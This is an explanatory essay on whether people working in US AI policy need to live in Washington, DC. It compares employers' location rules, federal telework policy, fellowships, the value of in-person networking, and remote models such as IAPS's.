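# Whether AI policy professionals need to live in Washington, DC

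## AI policy jobs and where employers require people to live

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments should do about artificial intelligence and getting them to do it. In the United States, much of this work involves writing, negotiating and carrying out federal laws, rules and budgets. Congress, the White House, the headquarters of most federal departments and many think tanks (organisations outside government that research policy and try to inform policymakers) are in Washington, DC. So people who want to enter the field often hear that they have to move to the DC area, meaning the city and the Maryland and Virginia suburbs within commuting distance.

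That advice can mean that people have to live in the DC area for as long as they do this work. It can also mean only that they have to spend time there, through regular trips or a stay of a few months, or that they should start their careers there, even if they later move away. Some work requires only a temporary stay, such as the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* run by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, which brings people to Washington for three months of in-person work. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours is also less strict than the usual advice. Its *AI policy in the US government* says most federal roles require a willingness to live in DC "or spend a lot of time there".

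How much of this holds depends on the job, and the jobs differ a good deal.

### What the jobs involve

Members of Congress have personal staff, who handle whatever reaches the member's office, and committees have their own staff, who specialise and do more of the drafting of laws. Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year on Senator Ben Ray Luján's team through TechCongress, a policy fellowship (a funded, fixed-term programme that trains people for policy work or places them in a government office or think tank). Her *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes two to five days of work behind each hearing the senator planned to attend. The team researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, summarised the material in a few pages, and wrote questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. Between hearings, she drafted bills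 with other offices, wrote oversight letters and sat in closed-door meetings with chief executives. News regularly disrupted the day's plan. When Congress was in recess, the meetings stopped and work on long projects resumed. Burke's *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* divides the same job into research and policymaking, meetings with constituents and other interested parties, and support for the member. Even a short stay can include AI work. Genasci Smith's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* recounts a summer handling AI and cybersecurity for Senator John Hickenlooper.

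In the executive branch, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, while the Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' budgets and regulations. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on advanced chips and houses the government's main AI testing unit, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the unit's parent agency, gives its new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump had ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". The unit's staff do technical work, such as testing companies' models before release and building evaluations of cyber and biological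 capabilities, and they also write memos and briefings for the rest of government.

Think tank researchers read, write and brief, but junior ones also do a lot of organising. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, expects its research analysts to review literature, build datasets, co-write reports, and attend briefings around Washington and summarise them for colleagues. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, expects more logistical work. Its *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, a job on countries' efforts to build their own AI capacity, includes roundtables, "salon dinners", contact lists and travel itineraries as well as papers and op-eds. The free-market R Street Institute describes something closer to a writing job in its *Fellow, Technology and Innovation*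 (2026): issue briefs, blog posts, comments on proposed regulations, help with testimony, and an occasional panel or briefing.

Advocacy groups try to influence decisions, partly by reacting quickly in public. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the advocacy group ARI presented the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Advocacy groups also try to persuade the public, which doesn't require a Washington office. The position in the Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff / Program Operations (Public Engagement)* (2026) is in San Francisco, while the group's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is in DC.

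Company policy teams meet with congressional staff and officials. Nickelson used meetings with lobbyists to ask technical questions that exposed weak claims, and someone at the company has to prepare answers to such questions. Policy staff also follow bills, draft comments on proposed rules and work out with government how it may test the company's models.

State governments offer much the same mix of drafting, briefing and enforcement work outside Washington, DC. 80,000 Hours singles out legislatures, governors' offices and agencies in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State. It notes that states move faster than the federal government and that their jobs attract less competition, though a federal law could override what they do.

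### What think tanks ask for

An in-person role requires working at the employer's office on all or nearly all working days. A hybrid role requires some office days each week, so the employee has to live within commuting distance. A remote-first organisation arranges its work so that staff need not share an office, though it may still require some staff to be based in a particular city. Employers use these terms loosely, so candidates can learn more from the number of required office days than from the label.

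CNAS is one of the stricter employers on location. It wants its AI and technology researchers to be "based in Washington, D.C. or willing to relocate upon job offer", and it set the same condition for senior people in *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program*. For the junior post in *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Defense Program*, it adds that this is "a fully in-person role". The duties partly explain this, since the person books venues and caterers and helps run wargames with senior officials. The researcher also works with adjunct fellows who may be non-resident, so CNAS does not apply the rule to everyone who contributes to its work.

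CSET has recently advertised jobs as hybrid rather than fully in-person, though it has an office near Union Station and sends its analysts to events in the city. In September 2025 it was hiring a data research analyst to work at least two to three days a week in the DC office, and in May 2026 it used the same wording for an engineer. It listed a data scientist job, with a deadline of 1 June, as "Hybrid 2 Days", and the July research analyst jobs, some of them on a new frontier AI team, only as "Hybrid". Georgetown reviews these designations regularly and can change them.

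The autumn 2026 openings are even vaguer. CSET's main AI post still open in late October was for someone to lead its frontier AI team. *Frontier AI Research Lead* places the job in the United States and lists "flexible work arrangements", but doesn't give a number of office days. This may not allow fully remote work, since the lead manages a team and briefs policymakers, and every recent CSET post with a stated arrangement has been hybrid. Candidates who want to live outside Washington should ask CSET whether they can.

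Two other Washington think tanks fall between CNAS and R Street, though neither job is strictly an AI post. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) job, *Program Manager & Research Associate* (2026), was in innovation policy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) job, *Senior Associate, Government Capacity*, was about how well government agencies function.

| Employer | Role | Date | Where the work is done |
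|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Research assistant or associate, technology and national security | Open August 2026 | Washington; relocate on job offer |
| CNAS | Research assistant or associate, defence | Open July 2026 | Washington, fully in person |
| CSET | Data scientist | Deadline 1 June 2026 | Hybrid, 2 office days a week |
| CSET | Research analysts, including frontier AI | Deadline 6 July 2026 | Hybrid, days not stated |
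| CSET | Frontier AI research lead | Open October 2026 | United States; office days not stated |
| CSIS | Programme manager and research associate | Posted 14 January 2026 | Primarily in person, some remote work |
| FAS | Senior associate, government capacity | Open August 2026 | Hybrid, generally 2–3 days on site |
| R Street Institute | Fellow, technology and innovation | Posted 21 May 2026 | DC office most of the week, or fully remote |

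Most of these jobs require living in or near the DC area. Hybrid jobs allow a somewhat longer commute. Someone in Philadelphia could take the train to the office two days a week, though they would have to pay train fares and lose some sleep. CSET offers no relocation assistance, so an analyst earning $72,000 to $80,000 a year pays for the move. R Street is the exception. It offers the same job, with the same duties and salary range of $80,000 to $90,000, to people in its DC office and to remote workers, who travel occasionally.

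Job postings show where employers require people to work, but they are poor evidence that being there makes the work better. Whoever takes the CNAS defence job must work in the office, and employers have many reasons to want that, including supervision, habit and a university's staffing rules. FAS does give a reason tied to the work, since much of the job is meeting federal officials in Washington, but nobody has compared the results with those of a colleague who travels in for meetings. R Street's terms show that one employer will accept remote fellows for AI work, but not whether those fellows have as much influence as the ones in the office.

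### Federal offices

The rules for federal employees are stricter, and they changed abruptly. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the heads of executive departments and agencies to end remote work arrangements and bring employees back to their duty stations full-time (The White House, *Return to In-Person Work*, 2025). The heads could make exemptions they thought necessary.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, turned this into detailed guidance in its *Guide to Telework and Remote Work in the Federal Government* (2025). The guide distinguishes teleworkers, who have a desk at an agency office and work elsewhere part of the time, from remote workers, who have no regular duty to come to an agency office and should generally live outside commuting distance of one. Under the current rules, employees normally do all their work at the agency's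 worksite. Regular telework days need an approved exemption, and occasional telework, such as during a snowstorm, needs approval case by case.

Exemptions exist for disability, for a qualifying medical condition and for "other compelling reasons" that the agency head certifies. OPM's examples of compelling reasons are narrow:

- military spouses who work remotely;
- spouses of Foreign Service members posted overseas, if they already have a remote agreement;
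- employees who already work remotely and are married to a federal employee working in the same area.

A specialist in Denver who would simply rather stay in Denver is not on the list.

The share of federal employees who teleworked fell from 40% to 12% in fiscal 2025 (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Federal telework participation fell 73% in fiscal 2025, OPM report says*, 2026). Yet 55% were still eligible to telework (Federal News Network, *Federal telework decreased by 73% from 2024 to 2025*, 2026), so eligibility is now a poor guide to whether a manager will allow it. Unions have won back some telework. An arbitrator found that the Forest Service broke its union contract when it cancelled telework and remote work agreements en masse (Wagner, *Arbitrator restores telework and remote work at the Forest Service*, 2026). In October, the Federal Labor Relations Authority upheld a challenge to a similar rollback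 at the health department (Heckman, *HHS telework rollback challenge upheld by FLRA*, 2026). Those rulings rest on particular union contracts, so a newcomer to AI policy can't count on similar protection.

In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Telework Accommodations for Disabilities* (2026), Kupor and Lucas, the heads of OPM and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, claim that the office rule improves training, supervision and teamwork. But when OPM reported to Congress on the drop in telework, it did not address whether service had improved, according to Federal News Network's *OPM’s telework report leaves out performance metrics, cost savings* (2026).

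The order sends people back to their duty stations, which need not be in Washington. The clearest example in AI policy is CAISSI, the renamed testing centre, which has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. When NIST (2025) advertised an AI evaluation job there in December 2025, at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, the duty station could be either city. Work at the centre is in person, though NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says that "some forms of engagement" may permit other arrangements. A person can therefore do federal AI work full-time from a federal office in San Francisco, but as of 30 September 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

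The order covers only the executive branch, not Congress. Practice varies among congressional offices, but 80,000 Hours describes government policy roles in general as typically in-person office jobs. Nickelson's account of hearings, late votes and sudden meetings is consistent with this description.

### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship is one of the main ways into AI policy for people without policy experience. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays fellows to work on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Under the 2027 terms, fellows first work remotely, then visit Washington, and then live there.

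From January to March 2027, fellows train remotely and part-time so they can keep their current jobs, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people from across the policy world. In April and May they look for a host organisation with Horizon's help. Full-time placements begin around the summer, and Horizon requires fellows to live in the DC area throughout the placement. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, get six months at a think tank and a base salary of $78,000. Fellows get twelve months and $130,000, senior fellows get twelve months and at least $190,000, and a second term is possible. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards relocation. Applications closed on 30 August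 2026.

The programme therefore requires fellows to live in Washington at the start of their policy careers, for as little as six months, but not afterwards. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government. This figure does not isolate the effect of living in Washington, because Horizon also selects its fellows carefully, trains them and pays their salaries. People who want the training without a placement can apply to a separate Career Accelerator, which Horizon runs online from September to May (Horizon, 2026).

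### Citizenship and the right to work

Citizenship rules exclude some people from these jobs wherever they live. By law, most US government agencies may employ only citizens, according to the Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment*. The Library itself can hire a non-citizen if it finds no qualified citizen and the other legal conditions are met, but that is too unlikely to plan a career around. CAISI requires citizenship in both San Francisco and Washington. 80,000 Hours notes that permanent residents (green card holders) can get some staff jobs in Congress, though with more difficulty.

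Citizenship and visa rules vary between think tanks, and sometimes between posts at the same one. CNAS requires citizenship for its defence post but only the legal right to work in the United States for its AI post. CSET will not sponsor a visa for any of the posts in the table, so a foreign researcher needs permission to work from some other source. The Horizon Fellowship also requires eligibility to work in the country, and Horizon's Career Accelerator generally expects it, so even an online programme can be closed to somebody abroad. For its own staff post of *Program Director (Talent)*, which is in person in Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service will sponsor a visa.

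## The case for living in Washington

The case for living in Washington rests mostly on the value of personal contacts. The government "runs on networks", according to 80,000 Hours, and politicians don't have time to master every issue, so they rely on advisers they trust. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), a newsletter on policy careers, explains how interns can use a summer in the city to meet people who can help them get a job there.

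Much of the drafting of federal bills, rules and budgets happens in Washington, and that matters more to someone who wants to work on AI policy than where most federal employees work. Most of the federal workforce is outside the DC area, but most federal employees don't make policy. The government needs people all over the country to nurse veterans, direct air traffic, look after parks and process benefit claims.

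Even so, for most federal roles, 80,000 Hours asks only that readers be willing to "live in or regularly travel to DC". Someone could do that by living in Chicago and flying in every other week, but few government offices would accept this, so the travel option is mostly useful to researchers and advocates outside government. An older 80,000 Hours guide, *Congressional staffing*, says more bluntly, "If you can, move to DC", because moving makes it easier to meet people. According to The Borgen Project's *How to Get a Job Working for Congress*, the Congressional Management Foundation gives job-seekers the same advice for the same reason.

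These advisers aren't neutral, or entirely independent of each other. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to work in Washington, and 80,000 Hours recommends Horizon's fellowship and sends readers to its guides. Horizon does know the job market well. *How to shape policy from outside government* says Horizon bases its career guidance on conversations with hundreds of hiring managers, policy leaders and people trying to enter the field. But Horizon probably learned more from those conversations about how people succeed in Washington than about how they would have done elsewhere.

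Advocates of living in Washington argue that it helps people find jobs, earn officials' trust before a crisis, learn unwritten rules and join the informal conversations that shape decisions. Some of these benefits require much less time in the city than others.

### How a contact becomes a job

Many congressional offices don't advertise their openings and instead promote from within or hire people they already know of, according to 80,000 Hours. Job seekers usually respond by arranging coffee chats, which are short one-to-one conversations, in person or by video, to get advice and build a professional contact. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual for someone entering a new professional circle in Washington to have 20 to 30 of these.

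In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter in June 2026, Jarom Gordon, a Horizon employee and recent congressional intern, explained how interns can network to find a job. Gordon tells them to start with their own office, where colleagues already expect interns to ask for help and may know of an opening in an allied office. Interns should say exactly what kind of job they want and end each chat by asking who else to talk to. They can then write to strangers who share their university, home state or policy area.

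Suppose Ruth, a computer science student in Ohio, gets a summer internship with one of her state's senators. She spends most of it answering phones. In her second week she asks for 20 minutes with the legislative director, who runs the office's policy work, and says she wants a junior job in Congress that includes some technology work. The director introduces her to a former colleague in another office, who suggests two more people. By August she has had 25 of these conversations and written a good memo on chip exports.

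Ruth then goes back to Ohio for her final year and sends her contacts an update every couple of months. In April one of them mentions that a colleague is leaving and that the office hasn't posted the job. The contact passes on her CV, the legislative director vouches for her work, and the office interviews her that week. She gets the job and moves to Washington.

Ruth learned about the job through the referral, and the office learned that someone it trusted had seen her work. An email would have been enough to tell her about the job, but nobody could have vouched for her work this way without the summer she had spent working with the legislative director. But she was in Ohio when she heard about the opening, so even in a story that closely follows the standard advice, she needed to spend only a few months in Washington, not live there permanently.

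Gordon also advises interns to use events mainly to set up one-to-one conversations. The advice comes with joke numbers, and the editor's note in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter warns of "wholly made-up data". The unit is the "microhire", a one-in-a-million chance of eventually getting a job. A well-chosen coffee chat is worth 8,000 microhires, and a typical conversation at a large networking event is worth 600.

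Julie Chon's career shows a longer chain of contacts. She worked in finance for six years, then volunteered for John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign and made friends with two of his speechwriters. They helped her find a job at the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, which led to another at the Democratic Policy Committee. There she got to know Shawn Maher, who later hired her onto the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Her story, told by 80,000 Hours, shows how useful contacts are, but careers guides leave out people who made as many friends and never got the job.

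This argument applies mainly to people early in their careers. Experienced people still benefit from referrals, but theirs come from former colleagues, who will still remember them after a move.

### Whom officials call in a crisis

A policy window is a short period, sometimes only weeks, when an issue has attention and policy change becomes possible. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance and passed Congress about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Officials can't learn a technical subject from scratch in that time, or check the judgement of a dozen strangers, so they call people they already trust. When COVID-19 arrived, biosecurity specialists who had worked on the subject for years became sought-after advisers almost overnight, and it was probably too late for anyone else to start making contacts.

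So the adviser has to answer a staffer's small questions correctly while few people care about the issue. When the issue becomes urgent, the staffer calls the adviser, whose suggestions reach the people writing the draft while they can still change it.

Chon later saw this from the government's side. After the 2008 financial crisis, she got to know academics and financiers with ideas for preventing another one, and chose two of them to present to senators and staff. According to 80,000 Hours, they helped make the case for strong regulation of derivatives, which soon went into a draft bill and became an important part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Chon had to know these experts and think they would persuade her colleagues, but that doesn't mean they had to live in Washington.

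The same guide cites a study which found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The departure didn't change where the lobbyists lived or what they knew about Congress, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. This suggests that living in Washington is valuable largely because it helps people build relationships with particular people, and that it is much less valuable to someone who moves there and doesn't build any.

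Unlike the job search, informal contact with colleagues continues throughout a career. Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs an energy think tank, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that some people he knew when they were congressional interns now hold very influential positions, after ten years of joking and swapping news with him. People working on AI policy may not have ten years to build such relationships. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should choose routes that get them "in the room" quickly, such as fellowships or jobs in Congress. On that view, delaying a move to Washington is a real disadvantage.

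### Learning the unwritten rules

Emmy Ly, a security engineer who became a communications intern, wrote for TechCongress (2025) about the "unspoken habits and expectations" of technology policy. Ly learned them by talking to congressional staff and think tank researchers and by going to events on Capitol Hill. 80,000 Hours recommends congressional internships, even ones that involve no AI work and a lot of phone calls, because interns learn how people in Washington talk and think. This understanding is part of their career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, knowledge and credentials that help them get later jobs.

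Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said in a May 2026 interview in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter that an expert may not know which committee to approach, who really makes the decision or what a good meeting with a staffer looks like. An expert who seems to waste the staffer's time can lose much of the credibility earned by their public work. Chilson also sees people from the AI world propose laws assuming that enforcers will read the definition of AI as its drafters meant it. Enforcers have their own motives, which newcomers tend to learn by losing a few arguments.

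Other rules concern the form of written work. Before he joined the State Department, Moss worked at a think tank whose standard product was a paper full of regression tables. In government he never saw one. He got summaries, usually a page or less, that told him what he needed to know to make a decision. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that he stopped running those regressions when he returned to think tank work. Ruth would learn the same lesson with less wasted work when the legislative director handed back her six-page memo and asked for one page.

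People outside Washington can read a rule like this once it is written down, and Horizon publishes many of them. It is harder to publish the corrections a beginner gets on their own memo, or the way a supervisor behaves in a tense meeting. Even so, Chilson advises people who have never been in a policymaker's office to find someone who can tell them how to use the meeting, and they could get that advice by phone.

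AI policy professionals have reason to start their careers in Washington, or at least to spend some time there early on. They keep most of what they learn when they leave. They lose track of who holds which job, since staff and priorities change quickly, but regular visits and calls can partly fix that.

### Decisions made before the meeting

80,000 Hours warns that government decisions often come out of informal conversations rather than formal processes. In an interview with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Moss says that anyone who walks into a meeting without already knowing what everybody there thinks has "already lost", because the others have settled their positions beforehand. A scientist who joins 25 officials from different agencies, 20 of whom they have never seen before, can't tell who objects to what or why.

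Conversations before a formal meeting let people change a proposal while it's still easy to change. Suppose Ruth, now in her first job, has lunch with someone from another senator's office and hears that the senator will oppose a bill because of one definition. She tells her legislative director, who resolves the disagreement by working out new wording with the other office before the senators discuss the bill. No record of the formal meeting would show that the lunch mattered. Moss advises people never to waste a meal or a happy hour, since they learn more about colleagues there than across a desk.

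Moss's main example is the US International Development Finance Corporation, which he helped design from a think tank. When he and his colleague Ben Leo first pitched the idea to Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Corker called it terrible and told them why. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation Corker's staffer was bringing them ideas for improving the proposal. Moss thinks this had to happen in private. He says most of his policy work now is writing one- and two-page memos for a single person, which he never publishes.

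This is one participant's account, and it's about development finance, but it separates planned communication from chance contact, which the advice to move tends to combine. A person could fly in for three meetings with a senator and can send a private memo from anywhere, but they have to be in the city already for a lunch that nobody planned. The argument for living in Washington is strongest for people inside government, who rely every week on knowing their counterparts in other offices and whose employers mostly require them to be there anyway.

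Useful chance meetings also happen outside Washington. In the early 1980s Tim Westmoreland, who worked for Congressman Henry Waxman, was meeting scientists at the Atlanta-based Centers for Disease Control when someone introduced him to a scientist who had noticed a deadly pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. Westmoreland later organised the first congressional hearing on AIDS, according to 80,000 Hours.

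### Why not use video?

One objection is that coffee chats work by video. A student in Ohio can ask a staffer for 20 minutes, explain what job she wants and get two more names without leaving home. Ly found newsletters, podcasts and posts on X useful for following the field, and Chilson says that congressional staff pay attention to the public conversation and sometimes invite people in because of it.

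People who favour moving can reply that the other person first has to agree to a video call. Gordon thinks people are more likely to agree to a chat with someone they have already met, which is much of the reason to go to events. A call also doesn't let the other person see how someone works over a summer. These points are sensible, but they support an internship or a series of visits about as well as a permanent move.

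Horizon itself does a lot of this remotely. Its online Career Accelerator, which is open to people at any career stage, matches each participant with a mentor who has policy experience, tells them about unadvertised jobs and introduces them to hiring managers. It also teaches DC networking by video. One past participant had expected the move into a Washington policy career to take years, and credits the programme with making it possible within months. Horizon chose that testimonial for an advertisement, so it may not be typical. Still, Horizon would be unlikely to run the programme if it thought people had to live in Washington before they could make useful contacts.

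Most participants will probably still have to move if they get a job. Horizon offers them up to $100,000 each for career development, which can include relocation to Washington for a specific policy opportunity. For people who are still deciding, it also co-hosted a three-day workshop there in August 2026, with officials, congressional staff and think tank researchers. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised the workshop to students.

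*Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, an early 2026 job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, requires the director of its remote programme to work in person in Washington. Horizon may just prefer to have its staff in one office. But participants outside Washington also rely on introductions from people who have spent years building contacts there, and someone without such a programme would have to find those people themselves.

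## The case for working from elsewhere

An organisation can have good contacts in Washington if a few of its staff get to know officials there. The rest can live where they like and spend their time finding out what those officials need to know. This argument is strongest for researchers. A good paper on chip smuggling can take months of reading and checking, and the lunches and happy hours that help a congressional staffer would mostly interrupt the person writing it.

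Good researchers are also scattered around the world. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on advanced AI, hires them in most countries. One of the jobs in its spring 2026 listing, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, was for someone who could read Chinese policy documents and explain them to policymakers in English. A person can read published documents as easily in Singapore as in Washington, and an employer that insisted on Washington would turn away many people with good enough Mandarin.

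According to IAPS's *Institutional Resilience Researcher*, a June 2026 job advertisement, most of the think tank's staff live in time zones between California's and Kenya's. An older IAPS advertisement, *Currently hiring for Policy and Standards Researchers*, listed a team that included a former cyber policy coordinator for Singapore's government and a former Israeli military intelligence officer. The former coordinator had also worked at a Washington think tank, so an employer that hires worldwide can still get people who know the city.

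### How IAPS divides the work

IAPS uses a "hub-and-spoke engagement model", in which the hub is a policy director who lives in the DC area and the spokes are researchers who lead briefings and draft quick responses in their own subjects. In early 2026, IAPS's *Policy Director* described the director's job as getting to know people in Congress and the agencies, deciding which opportunities are worth the team's time, advising researchers on how to present their work, and signing off anything sensitive. The director is supposed to do this without "pulling researchers away from deep work unnecessarily".

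Suppose a Senate staffer preparing for a Friday hearing asks the director on Tuesday how smugglers get AI chips into China. The director knows from experience that this staffer wants a single page that includes a number. Amir, a researcher in Seattle, has studied the subject for four months. He writes two pages that evening, the director cuts them to one, and on Wednesday Amir answers the staffer's questions by video. By Thursday he is back at work on his long paper. He didn't have to spend years getting to know Senate staff, and the staffer heard from someone who knows more about smuggling than the director does.

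Amir does depend on the director. If the director takes another job, Amir will lose some of the staffer's trust, much as lobbyists lost business when the senator they had worked for left office. Having researchers give their own briefings reduces this risk because officials get to know them too. Amir also misses out on the training he would have got in a Senate office, which will matter if he later wants to work in one.

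### Which IAPS staff can live elsewhere

IAPS described itself as "remote-first" in 2024, but its *Director of Government Affairs* job posting required the person hired to be in Washington for most of the year. Half the job was building relationships there and representing the think tank, and candidates already needed a strong network in the city.

Researchers have had much more freedom. For the older policy and standards jobs, IAPS preferred to have one of the two researchers in Washington but would hire both remotely. Its summer 2025 job ad, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*, let chip researchers live in most countries and required no travel. In 2026 IAPS offered the same freedom to the manager of its international strategy team, even though the manager leads the team's outreach to government agencies and companies.

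IAPS has changed its location requirements more often for the staff who run its fellowship and events. In 2025 it wanted its *(Senior) Programs Associate* to be in Washington unless the candidate was exceptional. In early 2026 it advertised a job with the same title as remote, with a preference for Washington. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* on stricter terms than either earlier posting.

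| Apply by | IAPS role | Where the person may live | Trips to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Director of government affairs | Washington for most of the year | Lives there |
| 2025, rolling | Programmes associate | Washington; remote if exceptional | Regular, if remote |
| August 2025 | Compute policy researchers | Most countries; Washington or Bay Area preferred | Optional |
| February 2026 | Policy director | DC area, with mostly remote-first work | Lives there |
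| March 2026 | Programmes associate | Most countries; Washington preferred | Optional, up to 4 weeks a year |
| March 2026 | International strategy researchers and manager | Most countries; Washington, London or Bay Area preferred | Optional |
| June 2026 | Institutional resilience researchers | Most countries; Washington preferred | Optional |
| September 2026 | Special projects staff | Washington or Bay Area; London if exceptional | Required, up to 4 weeks a year |

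IAPS's special projects staff have an obvious reason to be in Washington. IAPS now has a 45-seat office in Dupont Circle and brings about 30 fellows there every six months. It wants the new staff to run workshops for congressional staffers and introduce AI experts to national security officials. One of the proposed projects also needs someone who knows the Bay Area, because the job is to tell people in Washington what the AI companies are doing and keep technical people in California informed about Washington.

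The programmes staff went from mostly Washington to mostly remote and back within about a year, but the terms for researchers hardly changed, so this is not a general retreat from remote work. Still, when IAPS advertised for a policy director, it warned that it might adopt a hybrid policy later. Anyone who plans to take a research job there and stay in Lisbon has good reason to ask about that before accepting.

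### Does hiring in Washington concede the point?

GovAI has also built up its presence in Washington. It has offices there and in London, and remote staff in San Francisco and elsewhere. It opened the Washington office in 2025 and considers it "central" to its plans, according to *Head of US Policy*, a July 2026 GovAI job advertisement. GovAI hopes to expand its US policy team from six researchers, possibly to dozens. The head of US policy must be based in Washington, as must the chief of staff advertised in *DC Chief of Staff*, who will stand in for GovAI's leaders when they can't be there.

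GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes a job with more flexible terms. The manager must be in Washington while the fellowships run, from January to early April and from June to August. A hybrid arrangement is possible for the rest of the year, though GovAI would prefer someone who lives in the DC area year-round.

RAND, a much larger research organisation, has its headquarters in Santa Monica, California, and offices in several other American cities. It probably posted *AI Policy Research Associate*, a 2025 advertisement for a one-year job in Washington, San Francisco, Boston, Santa Monica or Pittsburgh. The employer preferred Washington and offered hybrid work, but would also consider fully remote candidates.

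Supporters of moving to Washington could cite all this hiring, which does show that an organisation trying to influence federal policy needs some people there. But the people IAPS requires to be in Washington mostly look after relationships or run events. IAPS lets a whole team and its manager live in other countries, which it would hardly do if it thought every researcher had to be in Washington too.

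GovAI's plans fit this explanation less well. GovAI wants more researchers in Washington, as well as people to represent them. It already has remote staff and a London office, so it presumably knows what it could get by hiring elsewhere. Its leaders seem to think that people who study US policy do better, or at least more useful, work when they are near the people who make it.

Even IAPS, the main example of remote AI policy work, pays staff more to be in Washington. It adds 10% to base pay there, the same as in San Francisco, and 5% in London. It tells research candidates that the extra money reflects the "added value of in-person stakeholder outreach". The premium is only a crude measure of how much more useful a researcher is in Washington, partly because it also helps with rent. But IAPS evidently thinks the benefit is too small to justify rejecting a better researcher who lives elsewhere.

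The weakest part of the case for working elsewhere may be the small number of jobs. IAPS was hiring one or two researchers for its four-person international strategy team, and its fellowship had nearly 6,000 applicants for 30 places. Someone who rules out the DC area gives up most jobs at stricter employers such as CNAS and CSET, and competes with applicants from all over the world for the remaining jobs.

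### Reaching officials from outside

People outside Washington sometimes reach very senior officials without knowing anyone in their offices. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes AI progress month by month and ends with superintelligent AI either killing everyone or leaving a few people with irreversible power. The next month, its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed it at length with the *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

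Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat in a separate interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried about this sort of thing. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The newsletter writer thezvi was impressed, writing in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real". A year later, Rodriguez and Cox counted Vance among the scenario's millions of readers.

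*AI 2027* was written in California and reached Vice President Vance within weeks through the press and the internet, without an introduction from a Senate staffer. But his answer about China was the standard objection to a pause, and there is no good evidence that the report changed a federal decision. Most people who publish a long document about AI also can't expect the vice president to read it.

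Another example is the IAPS international strategy team, whose members can live in most countries. IAPS reports that the team has strong relationships with people in the US and British governments and has co-written papers published by RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. IAPS wrote this description to recruit, and it doesn't specify which members maintain those relationships or where they live. Still, the account suggests that a team spread across countries can reach officials in both governments.

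Short visits are a compromise between living in Washington and staying away. The IAPS fellowship lasts 12 weeks and includes two in Washington, where fellows attend roundtables and talks with policymakers and AI experts. In summer 2026, fellows could work remotely or from Washington for the other ten weeks, so someone who lives in Texas could write at home with an expert's help.

IAPS evidently thinks two weeks are enough for useful introductions. It is less clear whether they are enough to influence anything, because fellows are there mainly to learn. Visitors who want to influence a decision also need an appointment, which is easier to get with a colleague in the city.

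### State capitals

Some important AI laws come from the states rather than Washington. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and undergo annual independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Illinois modelled the law on legislation in California and New York. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal regulation.

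Someone who wanted to help draft that law would have been better off in Springfield, the Illinois capital, than in Washington. This is a good reason not to move to Washington, but it's a poor argument for working from anywhere. State legislators also have staff, hearings and people they trust, so much of the case for living in Washington also applies to Springfield or Sacramento.

Federal politics can still affect state legislation. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed a bill on the most advanced AI models. The White House called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

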